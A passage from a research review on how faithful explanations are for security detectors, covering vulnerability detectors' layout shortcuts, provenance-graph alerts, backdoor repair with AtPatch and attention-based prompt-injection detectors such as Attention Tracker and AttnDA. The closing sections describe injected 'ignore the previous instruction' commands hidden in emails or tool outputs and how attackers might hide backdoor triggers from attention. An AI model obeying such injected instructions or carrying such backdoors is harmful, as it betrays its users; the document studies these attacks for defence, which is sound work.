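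Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, evaluated ten explanation methods on seven detectors, then checked explanations against the known faulty lines. For one method and detector, fidelity, a common measure of how accurately an explanation accounts for the model's prediction, was between 74% and 92%. Yet the explanations covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability and 18% to 66% of the lines involved in fixing it. Explanations that faithfully described a detector's reliance on a shortcut would produce this combination of high fidelity and low coverage. None of the ten methods uses attention weights, so the problem is not limited to attention.

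The edits support that reading. When Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable functions by hand, the detectors still flagged a significant portion of them. The detectors raised fewer false alarms on functions with the original repairs, so they had probably learned to recognise familiar repairs rather than the absence of a fault. Edits unrelated to the vulnerability could also reverse every detector's verdicts, though some detectors were more sensitive than others. Cheng and colleagues partly blame the explanation methods too, concluding that they also tend to select irrelevant features.

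### Detectors that depend on layout

An even simpler edit is to reformat the code, which changes line breaks and spacing but not what the program does. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues tried this in *Broken Promises* (2023) on detectors trained on Big-Vul. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of vulnerable functions flagged and the percentage of harmless ones passed. Guessing gives 50%. CodeT5+ is a transformer like LineVul, and ReVeal analyses the code as a graph.

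| Test code | LineVul | CodeT5+ | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 94.6% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted in the style of the Chromium browser | 58.8% | 59.2% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted, with comments removed and variables renamed | 50.4% | 50.7% | 62.3% |

Reformatting alone removed most of the transformers' advantage over guessing. The last row is harder to interpret, because a name such as *buffer_size* can be real evidence about what the code does.

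Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, gave all functions the same spacing in both training and testing, and LineVul scored an F1 of 39 on Big-Vul, compared with a published 91. If the detectors had learned to recognise faults and were only confused by a layout they hadn't seen in training, training on uniformly formatted code should have restored their accuracy. Other differences in the training could have contributed, but the gap is so large that layout was probably a major shortcut.

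Steenhoek and colleagues also compared the code that influenced the detectors with statements that can cause a fault, such as array accesses and calls to *strcpy*. The overlap was below 50% for most models. Marking these statements in the input improved F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points.

In one case from Imgrund and colleagues, LineVul correctly flagged a function from the programming language PHP that converts a variable to a number without checking its type. But the heatmap highlighted a harmless line that creates a table of zeros, *float matrix[3][3]*. The most highlighted tokens, *float* and two pairs of curly brackets, occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training data and only 67 harmless ones. Imgrund and colleagues then wrote the numbers in that line in an unusual but equivalent way and changed some line breaks. LineVul no longer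 flagged the function, although the fault was still there. The heatmap seems to have revealed that LineVul was relying on a shortcut, though the new line breaks may have contributed to the change of verdict.

Over many functions, however, the attention ranking had surprisingly little to do with the verdicts. While reformatting ruined LineVul's accuracy, the share of functions in which a faulty line ranked first fell only from 40.3% to 37.0%. For CodeT5+ it even rose, from 38.7% to 44.8%. (The baseline for a random order was 26.9%. The percentages fit a test set of 181 functions, so these changes amount to about six and eleven functions.)

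Imgrund and colleagues trained three versions of CodeT5+, one on the original code, one on reformatted code, and one on code already split into its basic symbols. When tested on the original code, the versions differed greatly in how well they detected vulnerabilities, but their line rankings were equally good. The researchers suggest that CodeT5+ attends to the right code but draws the wrong conclusions from it. Another possibility is that the first layer's attention shows little about how the model reaches its conclusion.

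| CodeT5+ trained on | Balanced accuracy | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 94.6% | 38.67% | 71.82% |
| Reformatted code | 83.2% | 38.67% | 71.82% |
| Code split into symbols | 59.5% | 38.67% | 71.82% |

Attention weights rank the lines equally well for an excellent detector and for one not much better than guessing, so the ranking can't explain why the first detector is excellent. The rankings are probably similar because the weights come mostly from the model's original training on code and barely changed when it was trained as a detector. The detector probably also relies on a shortcut that this kind of heatmap doesn't show. A ranking of lines could hardly show a shortcut based on layout, since layout is spread over the whole function.

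Training on reformatted code lowered LineVul's accuracy on the original test code to 83.6% but raised it to about 68% on reformatted code. On a separate dataset from Chromium and Debian, this version scored 64% and the ordinary version 50%. Training on reformatted code may therefore make a detector work better on new projects, even if it loses some accuracy on a familiar benchmark.

### Training a model to find the faulty line

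Li and colleagues' LOVA instead uses attention as evidence of where a fault is. They first planted a fault in line 70 of a program and asked a language model to find it. The model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which had received more attention than the others, while line 70 had received little. The weights therefore matched the model's answer rather than the location of the fault. When the researchers told the model to pay attention to line 70, attention to that line rose sharply and the model recognised the fault. The same instruction raised attention much less when line 70 was harmless.

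LOVA applies this to each line in turn:

1. It gives the model the numbered code and records how much attention the last token of the prompt puts on each line, in every layer.
2. It adds an instruction to pay attention to one particular line, and records the attention again.
3. It subtracts the first set of numbers from the second, and keeps the changes for that line and for the instructions.
4. After doing this for all lines, it passes the changes to a small classifier, which scores each line.

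On vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, LOVA with Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 19.5%, compared with 13.1% when the model named the faulty lines directly. Of the lines LOVA selected, 37.6% were faulty, but it found only 13.2% of all faulty lines. Its highest-ranked line was faulty in 24.5% of the functions, compared with 20.6% for Llama alone. With two other language models, the advantage on that measure was only half a percentage point. The gain was far larger on contracts written in Solidity (80.0% against 5.5%), but that dataset has only five types of fault.

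The comparison also favours LOVA because its classifier learned from examples with labelled lines, while the plain model did not. Like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, LOVA shows that attention contains useful information, and that extracting it takes extra training. It doesn't show that a line with a large weight is faulty, or that the line determined the model's answer.

*LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) locates faulty lines without using attention. One model flags vulnerable functions, and a second, trained on functions paired with their faulty lines, generates the lines it predicts are faulty. If a generated line isn't in the function, LocVul replaces it with the most similar line that is. The researchers compared LocVul with their own version of LineVul's attention ranking on Big-Vul.

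| Measure | Attention ranking | LocVul |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a faulty line in the top ten | 71.4% | 82.8% |
| Average of 1 / rank of the first faulty line | 43.6% | 79.4% |
| Median number of harmless lines before the first faulty one | 2 | 0 |
| Share of all faulty lines found by reading 1% of the code | 28.6% | 29.8% |

For around 60% of vulnerable functions, LocVul's output matched the faulty lines exactly. This makes it clearly more useful than the attention ranking to a programmer who wants to fix the code, although, judging by the last row, the advantage seems small for someone who reads only the top 1% of lines across a large codebase.

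But LocVul doesn't explain why a function was flagged. Its second model is separate from the one that flagged the function, and Kalouptsoglou and colleagues present this as an advantage because errors in the first model's reasoning don't carry over. If the first model flagged a function for its layout, the second might still point to the real fault, and the programmer wouldn't learn about the shortcut. The second model could have shortcuts of its own, since Kalouptsoglou and colleagues trained and tested it only on Big-Vul. Reformatting the test functions would be an easy way to check.

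### Searching for a circuit in Gemma-2-2b

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) used a circuit-tracing tool to study the internal workings of Gemma-2-2b as it labelled C and C++ functions vulnerable or safe. Gemma-2-2b is a small language model from Google with 26 layers of eight attention heads each. They used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from the PrimeVul dataset and didn't train the model for the task. They conclude that some heads respond to safe patterns, such as a check that data fits into memory, and that the model labels code vulnerable when these heads are inactive.

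They found the heads by comparing attention on vulnerable and safe functions that the model had labelled correctly. Each head's score is

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

where m is the average of the head's largest attention weight and H is the average entropy of its weights, which is higher the more evenly the head spreads them. A negative score means that the head's attention is more concentrated on safe code. All of the five highest-ranked heads had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

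A difference in function length could produce the same result. Suppose the vulnerable functions had 300 tokens and the safe ones 100. If a head always spread its attention evenly, whatever the code contained, its entropy would be ln 3 (about 1.10) higher on the vulnerable functions and its largest weight slightly smaller. Its score would be about −0.56, lower than that of any head in Gemma.

Al Atiiq and colleagues selected equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but don't describe matching them for length. The difference in length may be large, because PrimeVul draws partly on Big-Vul, where Steenhoek and colleagues counted an average of 146 risky statements in vulnerable functions and 50 in the others. Al Atiiq and colleagues also found far more active units in Gemma on vulnerable code, with counts of up to about 220,000 per layer. Each of Gemma's vectors has 2,304 entries, so these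 counts probably add up many positions and would rise with length too.

### What removing a layer can show

To test cause and effect, Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced the activity of whole layers with its average over the dataset and switched off some smaller parts. The table shows how many functions the model still labelled correctly.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|
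| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The first row shows 100% because the test included only functions that the model had already labelled correctly. The percentages fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions it labelled correctly, the intact model recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. The fall from 100% to 6% would mean that 78 of the 83 verdicts on vulnerable functions changed. Because every verdict was correct at the start, any disturbance can only lower accuracy, even if it changes verdicts at random.

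Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that the model classifies code as safe by default and that layer 11 signals a fault. The second column fits this poorly. Without layer 11, the model got 35% of the safe functions wrong. If it labelled those functions vulnerable, it applied that label to safe code about six times as often as to vulnerable code. It may also have stopped giving usable answers to some questions.

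Removing a whole layer can't identify a specific cause. A layer contains eight heads and thousands of neurons, and later layers depend on its output even for basic information about what the code does. The researchers removed only four of the 26 layers, so the results don't show whether layer 11 is unusual. In another experiment, they inserted an average vector from safe functions while the model processed vulnerable ones. This changed the most verdicts at layer 14, which they had not removed, and fewer than 20% of verdicts in layers 0 to 9.

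Removing 20 neurons is a more specific test, and the drop to 50.6% is more informative. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose these neurons because they were more active on vulnerable code. Removing 20 random neurons from the same layer would help show whether that choice mattered. Testing on functions matched for length would show whether the neurons respond to faults or only to length.

The most direct test of Al Atiiq and colleagues' account is the removal of head 2 in layer 0, one of the five heads that supposedly recognise safe code. If the model calls code vulnerable when these heads are inactive, removing one should make it call more safe functions vulnerable. Instead, about 95% of the safe functions kept the right label, and the model stopped recognising 38% of the vulnerable ones. The head evidently affects the verdict, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Other heads may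 have compensated on safe code, but this wouldn't explain the loss on vulnerable code. The researchers report no such test for the highest-ranked head.

The paper mentions an attack that would make a good experiment. If the model looks for signs of safety, an attacker could add useless checks to vulnerable code to make it pass. A researcher could add such checks to the 83 vulnerable functions, and add the same amount of other harmless code to copies of them. If only the checks changed the verdicts, that would be good evidence that the model looks for signs of safety. The experiment wouldn't require looking inside the model.

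Pairs of functions from before and after a fix would also solve most of the problem with length, because the two versions are usually almost identical. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs*, by rufimelo99, describes a study of 2,493 such vulnerable and secure pairs in 14 programming languages. The language models in that study strongly represented what the code does, but represented whether it is safe only weakly and diffusely. This makes it more likely that some of the large differences inside Gemma came from comparing different functions rather than from the faults.

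## Tracing errors in malware, network and system-log detectors

A programmer's fix shows roughly where the fault in a piece of code was, but malicious files and network attacks rarely come with such a record. Security teams do collect alerts that investigators have checked and found to be false alarms. These are useful for diagnosing a detector's errors because the team already knows the detector was wrong and only has to find out why.

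### From one false alarm to its cause

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, used their detector, XSEC, to classify network flows, which are summaries of the packets that two machines exchange. XSEC flagged a harmless flow as an attack, and its explanation listed five features, including a minimum time to live of 254. Time to live is a counter in each packet that every router on the way lowers by one. Most harmless flows in this dataset have a minimum of 31, and attacks often have higher values.

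Shreekumar and colleagues attribute the false alarm to the value of 254, but they did not change it and rescore the flow. A security team could do so in five steps:

1. Collect the trace, meaning the flow's features, its score, the threshold, the version of the detector and the explanation.
2. State the suspected cause in a form that a test can refute, such as "the detector flagged this flow because its minimum time to live is 254".
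3. Change that feature alone, from 254 to the usual 31.
4. Rescore the flow with the same detector.
5. Look for the same cause in other alerts.

Collecting the original features guards against errors in the explanation. For an attack that XSEC missed, the published table gives the minimum time to live as 31 in one column and 0 in another. A team that relied on the incorrect value would test the wrong change.

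If the threshold is 0.5 and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.20, the flag depended on the value of 254. If the score only falls to 0.88, the value was not necessary for the flag, but another feature may contain the same information. For example, the record may also include a maximum time to live, which would still be 254. The team should then change both, since a real flow from a differently configured machine would differ in both.

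The same change is also useful to test on a real attack. XSEC correctly flagged one with a minimum time to live of 254, and two more of the highlighted features had the same values as in the false alarm. The two explanations look almost the same, although only one flag was right. If the attack also passes when its minimum time to live is changed to 31, the detector relied on the same feature there, and an attacker might evade it by changing a setting.

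That would make time to live a shortcut, like the layout of code in the vulnerability detectors. Both 31 and 254 are one below common starting values for the counter (32 and 255), so the feature may mostly show which machines generated the traffic. Shreekumar and colleagues warn that time to live doesn't indicate attacks in general.

When looking through other alerts, the team needs a comparison group. Finding a value of 254 in 240 of last month's 300 false alarms doesn't by itself link the value to the errors. If 80% of the harmless flows that the detector passed also had it, the value is equally common in both groups.

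CrowdStrike, a security company, has used explanations in this way on a working detector. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for intruders misusing CrowdStrike's own products, for example by logging in to a customer's account and switching off its protections. Each alert lists the risk factors it triggered and the features that contributed most to its anomaly score. The system identifies these features with SHAP, an attribution method, rather than with attention weights.

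During a five-month trial, investigators reviewed 173 of the system's alerts and found 23 real cases and 150 false alarms. They noticed that certain factors kept appearing in the explanations of the false alarms. Some had been triggered by mistake, so the team corrected the data behind them. It also removed some factors and reweighted others. Drew and colleagues don't report how much each change helped, so the trial shows that explanations can suggest causes of false alarms, but not how often those suggestions were right.

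### Provenance graphs

Attacks on a computer usually take several steps, and a log lists them among thousands of ordinary events. A provenance graph connects these events. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) defines the graph's nodes as processes, files and network sockets (the endpoints of connections), and its edges as actions such as reading, writing and executing. If a web server starts a command shell, which reads a password file and connects to an outside address, the graph links the server to the shell, and the shell to the file and the address.

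If the detector is a graph attention network, a designer can draw the edges with the largest weights as a suspected attack path. For example, if a shell's node gives a weight of 0.7 to the web server, 0.2 to a log file and 0.1 to itself, the designer draws the edge from the server thickest. If the network has several layers, the designer also has to combine the weights along each route, as GATT does.

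Such a drawing always highlights something, as a heatmap of words does, so even an ordinary software update produces some thick lines. Updates are already a common problem for these detectors because they change files and network traffic in ways that can resemble an attack.

### PROVEX

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts on provenance graphs without using attention weights. It builds on KAIROS, an existing detector that predicts the type of each event from the past activity of the processes and files involved. The worse the prediction, the higher the event's anomaly score. KAIROS adds up the scores over 15-minute windows, links suspicious windows that involve the same processes or files, and raises an alert if the total is high enough.

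PROVEX then applies three explanation methods, each of which learns a mask that gives every edge an importance between 0 and 1:

- GraphMask looks for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the high anomaly scores in a window.
- GNNExplainer finds the neighbouring edges that most influenced the score of a single event.
- VA-TGExplainer learns a range of possible masks for an event and averages them.

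Dhanuka and Rastogi added VA-TGExplainer because a slightly different starting point could make the standard methods select different edges, especially when several routes through the graph carried the same information. VA-TGExplainer also estimates how uncertain each edge's importance is, but PROVEX does not yet include these estimates in its reports to analysts.

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The logs contain 118,635 events, of which 10,833 had high anomaly scores. To check the explanations, they removed individual edges and ran the detector again.

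| Edge removed | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Still an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server to shell | 0.85 | −78% | no |
| Shell to a file in the temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | no |
| Shell to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | no |
| Login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | yes |
| Task scheduler to the temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | yes |

The ranking matches the effects, and removing any one of the top three edges canceled the alert. Their effects add up to 171%, so they must overlap. For instance, removing the edge for the web server starting the shell may have changed how the detector processed the shell's later actions.

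However, KAIROS adds up the scores of individual events, so removing a high-scoring event lowers the total even if no other score depended on it. PROVEX also starts with the 25 highest-scoring events in each window. A list of those events, without any explanation method, might have done just as well in this test. Dhanuka and Rastogi leave comparisons with simple baselines, such as random edges, to future work.

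GNNExplainer's average comprehensiveness was 0.82 and its average sufficiency was 0.15. Both are good results under the definitions used earlier, where sufficiency should be low. But elsewhere in the paper, Dhanuka and Rastogi define sufficiency so that higher is better, and their sample output has a value of 0.81. Comparing PROVEX with another method therefore requires knowing which definition applies.

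### The attacker's path and the path to the score

The attacker's path from the web server to the outside address is different from the path by which the detector reached its score, even when a display draws both on the same graph. An attacker might copy files with the company's usual backup program, a step that is part of the attack but barely raises the score. A rare event can raise the score even if it is harmless.

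In the PROVEX test, KAIROS flagged some unusual but legitimate events after the attack, such as a maintenance process doing something atypical. According to Dhanuka and Rastogi, the explanation correctly reflected the detector's reasoning, so it was a faithful account of a false alarm. An analyst who took the highlighted edges for the attacker's path would have investigated an intrusion that had not happened.

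They also report that the explanations match the known steps of the attack, but only the removal test gives evidence about whether the explanations are faithful.

The display may omit even parts of the attacker's path. KAIROS builds the graph it shows analysts around the nodes it found suspicious, so it can leave out steps that looked normal. Other steps may never be logged. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two monitoring tools most used for provenance graphs adequately covers changes to environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), although attackers often exploit these variables.

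The distinction affects what people do next. To contain an attack, an analyst should follow everything the shell touched, even if it didn't influence the score. The detector's builder needs to know which events raised the score in order to prevent the next false alarm.

### How security researchers judge explanations

In 2020, Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanations in security, which Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, still use as a basis for their own tests:

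- Descriptive accuracy: removing the features that the explanation ranks highest changes the prediction.
- Sparsity: only a few features get high importance.
- Completeness: the method gives a meaningful explanation for every input.
- Stability: repeated runs give the same explanation.
- Robustness: an attacker cannot easily manipulate the explanation.
- Efficiency: the explanation arrives quickly enough to be useful.

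Only descriptive accuracy directly tests faithfulness. The other criteria matter in practice, since an analyst can't use an explanation that takes an hour or changes each time it is generated, but an unfaithful explanation could satisfy most of them. Attention weights, for example, are available for every input, don't change between runs of a fixed model, and take almost no computation.

Alharbi and Syed have published a plan to compare the features behind a malware score with a list of the file's known behaviours. They have not published results. They say a match would show that the explanation is plausible, not that the decision is correct. One of their baselines, which ranks features by their overall importance to the model and gives every file the same ranking, would also be useful in other studies. An explanation method that can't beat this baseline adds no information about the individual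 file.

### Building the explanation into the detector

Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC partly because attention weights are not always faithful. XSEC computes its verdict from the same quantities that produce the explanation, rather than explaining the verdict afterwards. During training it learns ten prototypes per class, vectors that represent typical patterns. Each prototype has a mask that selects some of the input's features.

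For a new input, XSEC applies each mask, converts the selected features into a vector and measures that vector's distance d from the prototype. The similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher similarity. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities. To explain the verdict, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

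Suppose the two best matches for a flagged flow have similarities of 2.0 and 0.5. The mask of the better match selects time to live and packet count, and the mask of the other selects time to live and packet length. The importance is then 2.5 for time to live, 2.0 for packet count and 0.5 for packet length.

These similarities determine the verdict, which is an advantage over a heatmap of attention weights. But the explanation is less exact about individual features. All the features in a mask get the same credit, even if the network that converts them into a vector relies on one and ignores another. In the example, packet count could get an importance of 2.0 without affecting the verdict. Importance is also never negative, so, like attention, it can't show that a feature counted against the verdict.

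XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy over five tasks: detecting malicious PDF files, phishing websites and network intrusions, and classifying Windows malware and network attacks. Ordinary neural networks without built-in explanations (the first baseline for each task) averaged about 98.2%. The gap was larger for false alarms on phishing websites, where XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless sites and the ordinary network 3.8%.

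The table compares XSEC's explanations for phishing websites with those from LIME and with averaged attention weights from a transformer. Stability is the share of the ten highest-ranked features that two runs have in common.

| Measure | XSEC | LIME | Averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Seconds to explain the test set | 1.4 | 18.2 | 6.4 |

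Shreekumar and colleagues report "100% stability", meaning that the same trained model always gives the same explanation for the same input. This is useful to an analyst who reopens an alert, but it doesn't show that a retrained model would give the same explanation. It also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a program that always highlighted the first feature would be 100% stable too, as are the attention weights that XSEC is meant to improve on.

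It doesn't guarantee similar explanations for similar inputs either. In another test, Shreekumar and colleagues made small changes to inputs to alter the explanation but not the verdict. The old and new explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME, where 1 means the relative importance of the features did not change. XSEC was much harder to manipulate than LIME, but its explanations did change.

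The evidence for faithfulness comes from three other tests. Shreekumar and colleagues kept the highlighted features and randomised the rest, moved the highlighted features into an input from another class, and randomised only the highlighted features. XSEC consistently did better than averaged attention and LIME. In the last test, however, occlusion, which changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, did best. The attention weights also came from a different model, so part of XSEC's advantage over averaged attention may reflect how the two models respond to randomised features.

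### Repairing a detector from its internal activity

Once a team has found the cause of an error, it can often correct the data or retrain the detector without the misleading feature. Two recent methods instead alter the detector's internal activity while it runs. They also test the diagnosis, because a repair aimed at the wrong part should have little effect.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a provenance graph to the neural network itself. The nodes are the neurons that become active for an input, and the edges are the connections between them. DeepProv compares the graphs for ordinary inputs with those for inputs that an attacker has altered to get past the detector. It switches off neurons that are active only on altered inputs, and moves the activity of other suspicious neurons towards its usual level on ordinary inputs. It keeps a change only if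 accuracy rises more on altered inputs than it falls on ordinary ones.

They tested the method on two malware detectors, named here after their data.

| Detector | Altered malware, before | Altered malware, after | Ordinary files, before | Ordinary files, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | 0.05% | 84.34% | 94.88% | 94.56% |
| Cuckoo | 52.58% | 87.85% | 95.4% | 94.96% |

(The paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain for Ember, 80.39 percentage points.) An existing defence that trains the detector on attacks did a little better, with 86.31% and 90.05%, but DeepProv needs no retraining. Combining the two gave the best results.

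The large gains are good evidence that the altered neurons helped to cause the misses, but they don't show which feature of a file misled the detector. The repair may also be specific to the attack it was designed for. In a model of handwritten digits, a repair designed for one attack raised accuracy under a second attack from 3.5% to 73.8%, but another repair raised accuracy under a different attack only from 5.9% to 9.2%. Each malware detector was tested against only one kind of attack. None of these detectors uses attention, so the results aren't evidence about attention weights.

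*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) works with attention and addresses backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and carry a label of the attacker's choice. The model then gives that label to any input with the trigger. A malware detector with a backdoor might classify every file that contains a certain string as harmless.

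Weng and colleagues first checked whether attention carries the effect of the trigger. They took 100 images on which an attack had worked and zeroed all attention to the trigger's positions. The attack then worked on only 3. When they did the same to other positions, one at a time, it still worked on 99.3 images on average. The trigger's positions also had very large attention weights, averaging 0.71. In this case, a heatmap would have highlighted the real cause of the error, as the removal test confirms.

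AtPatch uses a small classifier to find abnormal columns in the grid of attention weights, where each column contains the weights on one position. It replaces an abnormal column with that column's average on clean inputs and rescales the other weights so that each row still adds up to 1. For example, a row might put 0.70 on the trigger and 0.20 and 0.10 on two other positions. If the average weight at the trigger's position on clean inputs is 0.10, the new weights are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30.

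Across nine combinations of image data and attack, the attacks' average success rate fell from 98.83% to 0.46%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 0.1 points. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the success rate fell from 97.90% to 0.70%. Choosing the right columns was essential. When Weng and colleagues replaced random columns instead, one attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% with AtPatch.

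Attention is well suited to finding backdoors, because the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that overrides everything else in the input. A false alarm caused by several weak features would be much harder to find this way. A careful attacker might also train the model to use the trigger while assigning it little attention weight, as Pruthi and colleagues did with pronouns. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, and suggest combining several classifiers to make evasion harder. They did not test AtPatch on a security detector.

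### Whether explanations help analysts

None of these studies shows that explanations improve analysts' decisions. Dhanuka and Rastogi say they did no formal user study and based their usability claims on intuition and limited feedback. Alharbi and Syed would ask experts to rate their system's output if they get ethics approval, but ratings would not show whether the explanations improve the experts' decisions.

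CrowdStrike's trial comes closest, because its investigators worked on real alerts. About 13.3% of the new system's reviewed alerts were real cases, compared with 3.7% for the older rules. But the new system also used more data and a different scoring method, and Drew and colleagues did not compare investigators who saw the explanations with others who didn't. The higher rate therefore can't show how much the explanations helped anyone judge the alerts.

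To test directly whether highlights help, researchers could give analysts the same mixture of real attacks and false alarms with the detector's actual highlights, random highlights or none. The actual highlights would be useful if analysts made more correct decisions with them than with no highlights. If random highlights helped just as much, the benefit would have come from something other than their content, such as closer reading. The researchers should report results for false alarms separately, since convincing highlights could speed up work on real attacks while making analysts more likely to confirm the detector's mistakes.

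## Prompt-injection detectors that read attention

Some prompt-injection detectors take another model's attention weights as their input. Suppose an AI agent is summarising an email that contains a hidden instruction. The detector measures how much attention weight the agent's model puts on the user's request, and flags the email if it is too small. Displaying those weights explains the detector's score because the score is computed from them.

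An analyst will usually also want to know what the agent's model did with the hidden instruction, but the attention weights may not show this. If attention shifts to the email, the model may be about to obey the instruction or to warn the user about it.

### The focus score

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's attention on ordinary prompts and on prompts with an injection. On ordinary prompts, certain attention heads put much of their weight on the user's instruction. On prompts with an injection, these heads shifted weight from the user's instruction to the injected one, a shift the paper calls the distraction effect. The paper uses only the attention from the prompt's last token, because the model generates the first word of its response from that position.

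Let A_h(I) be the total weight that head h puts on the tokens of the user's instruction I. The focus score is the average of this total over a set H of selected heads:

FS = (1 / |H|) Σ A_h(I)

The detector flags a prompt when FS falls below a threshold. Using 1 − FS instead gives a score that is higher for more suspicious prompts, like the other detectors' scores. The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the detector doesn't need a second run.

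To select the heads, Hung and colleagues generated 30 random sentences and gave the model an instruction to say a random word. They made attacks by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of A_h(I) on both kinds of prompt, and kept the head if

(μ_ordinary − kσ_ordinary) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

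with k = 4. Three invented heads show what this rule keeps.

| Head | Ordinary prompts, mean (SD) | Attacks, mean (SD) | Result | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.04 | yes |
| B | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.35 (0.06) | −0.31 | no |
| C | 0.20 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) | −0.80 | no |

With head A alone and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags an email with a focus score of 0.33 and passes one with a score of 0.68. Head C separates the two kinds of prompt about as well as head A, but the rule discards it because its weight moves towards the user's instruction during an attack.

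In Llama 3 8B, the rule selected about three of the 1,024 heads, or about 0.3%. These heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a collection of short prompts. Using every head gave 0.821, and the stricter k = 5, which leaves about one head, gave 0.869. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two datasets. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta trained on known injections, reached 0.97 on one of them but only 0.75 on deepset.

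Hung and colleagues also found that types of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the user's instruction. They suggest that this shift is why models follow injections. But the comparison covers only a few types of attack, and a more persuasive injection could change both the model's attention and its response without one causing the other.

### Longer prompts from AI agents

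AgentDojo is a benchmark in which AI agents use tools such as banking and Slack, and an attacker hides instructions in what the tools return. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo with the same five models. (Kawasaki works for HiddenLayer, an AI security company that sponsored the research.) With heads selected on synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset and 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

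Their focus score differs from the published formula but matches Hung and colleagues' public code. It divides the weight on the instruction by the weight on the instruction and the data together:

FS_h = A_h(I) / (A_h(I) + A_h(D))

Dividing the attention on the instruction by the combined attention on the instruction and the data makes the score less sensitive to attention sinks. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on a sink at the start of the prompt, 0.12 on the instruction and 0.08 on the data. The published formula gives 0.12, and the ratio gives 0.60. If the sink's weight rises to 0.90 and the other two halve, the published formula gives 0.06, but the ratio is still 0.60.

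Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average over selected heads with a weighted sum over all heads, and call the result AttnDA. Apart from a small constant that keeps the weights stable, each head's weight is

w_h = (μ_attack − μ_harmless) / (σ²_attack + σ²_harmless)

For the three invented heads, this gives about −98 for A, −25 for B and 80 for C. Suppose A and B behave identically on two prompts, but C's attention to the user's instruction is 0.60 in one and 0.20 in the other. Attention Tracker gives both prompts the same score because it uses only A. AttnDA scores the first prompt higher by 80 × 0.40 = 32, because an increase in C's attention to the instruction was a sign of attack in the training data.

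The table shows the average AUROC on AgentDojo for each set of prompts the researchers used to select the heads or calculate the weights. InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject are other collections of attacks on agents.

| Training prompts | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 |
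| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA works well on AgentDojo only when trained on other AgentDojo prompts. Those prompts barely improve the original rule, so Hung and colleagues' use of artificial sentences to select the heads doesn't fully explain its poor performance.

The head weights suggest why Attention Tracker performs poorly on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, 140 of the 336 heads (41.7%) have a positive weight on AgentDojo, so they shift towards the user's instruction during an attack, as head C does. The original rule discards all of these heads. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly all the heads shift away from the instruction, as the rule assumes. For this model, Attention Tracker's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.44 even when Kawasaki and Lee selected its heads on that benchmark, while AttnDA's was 0.88.

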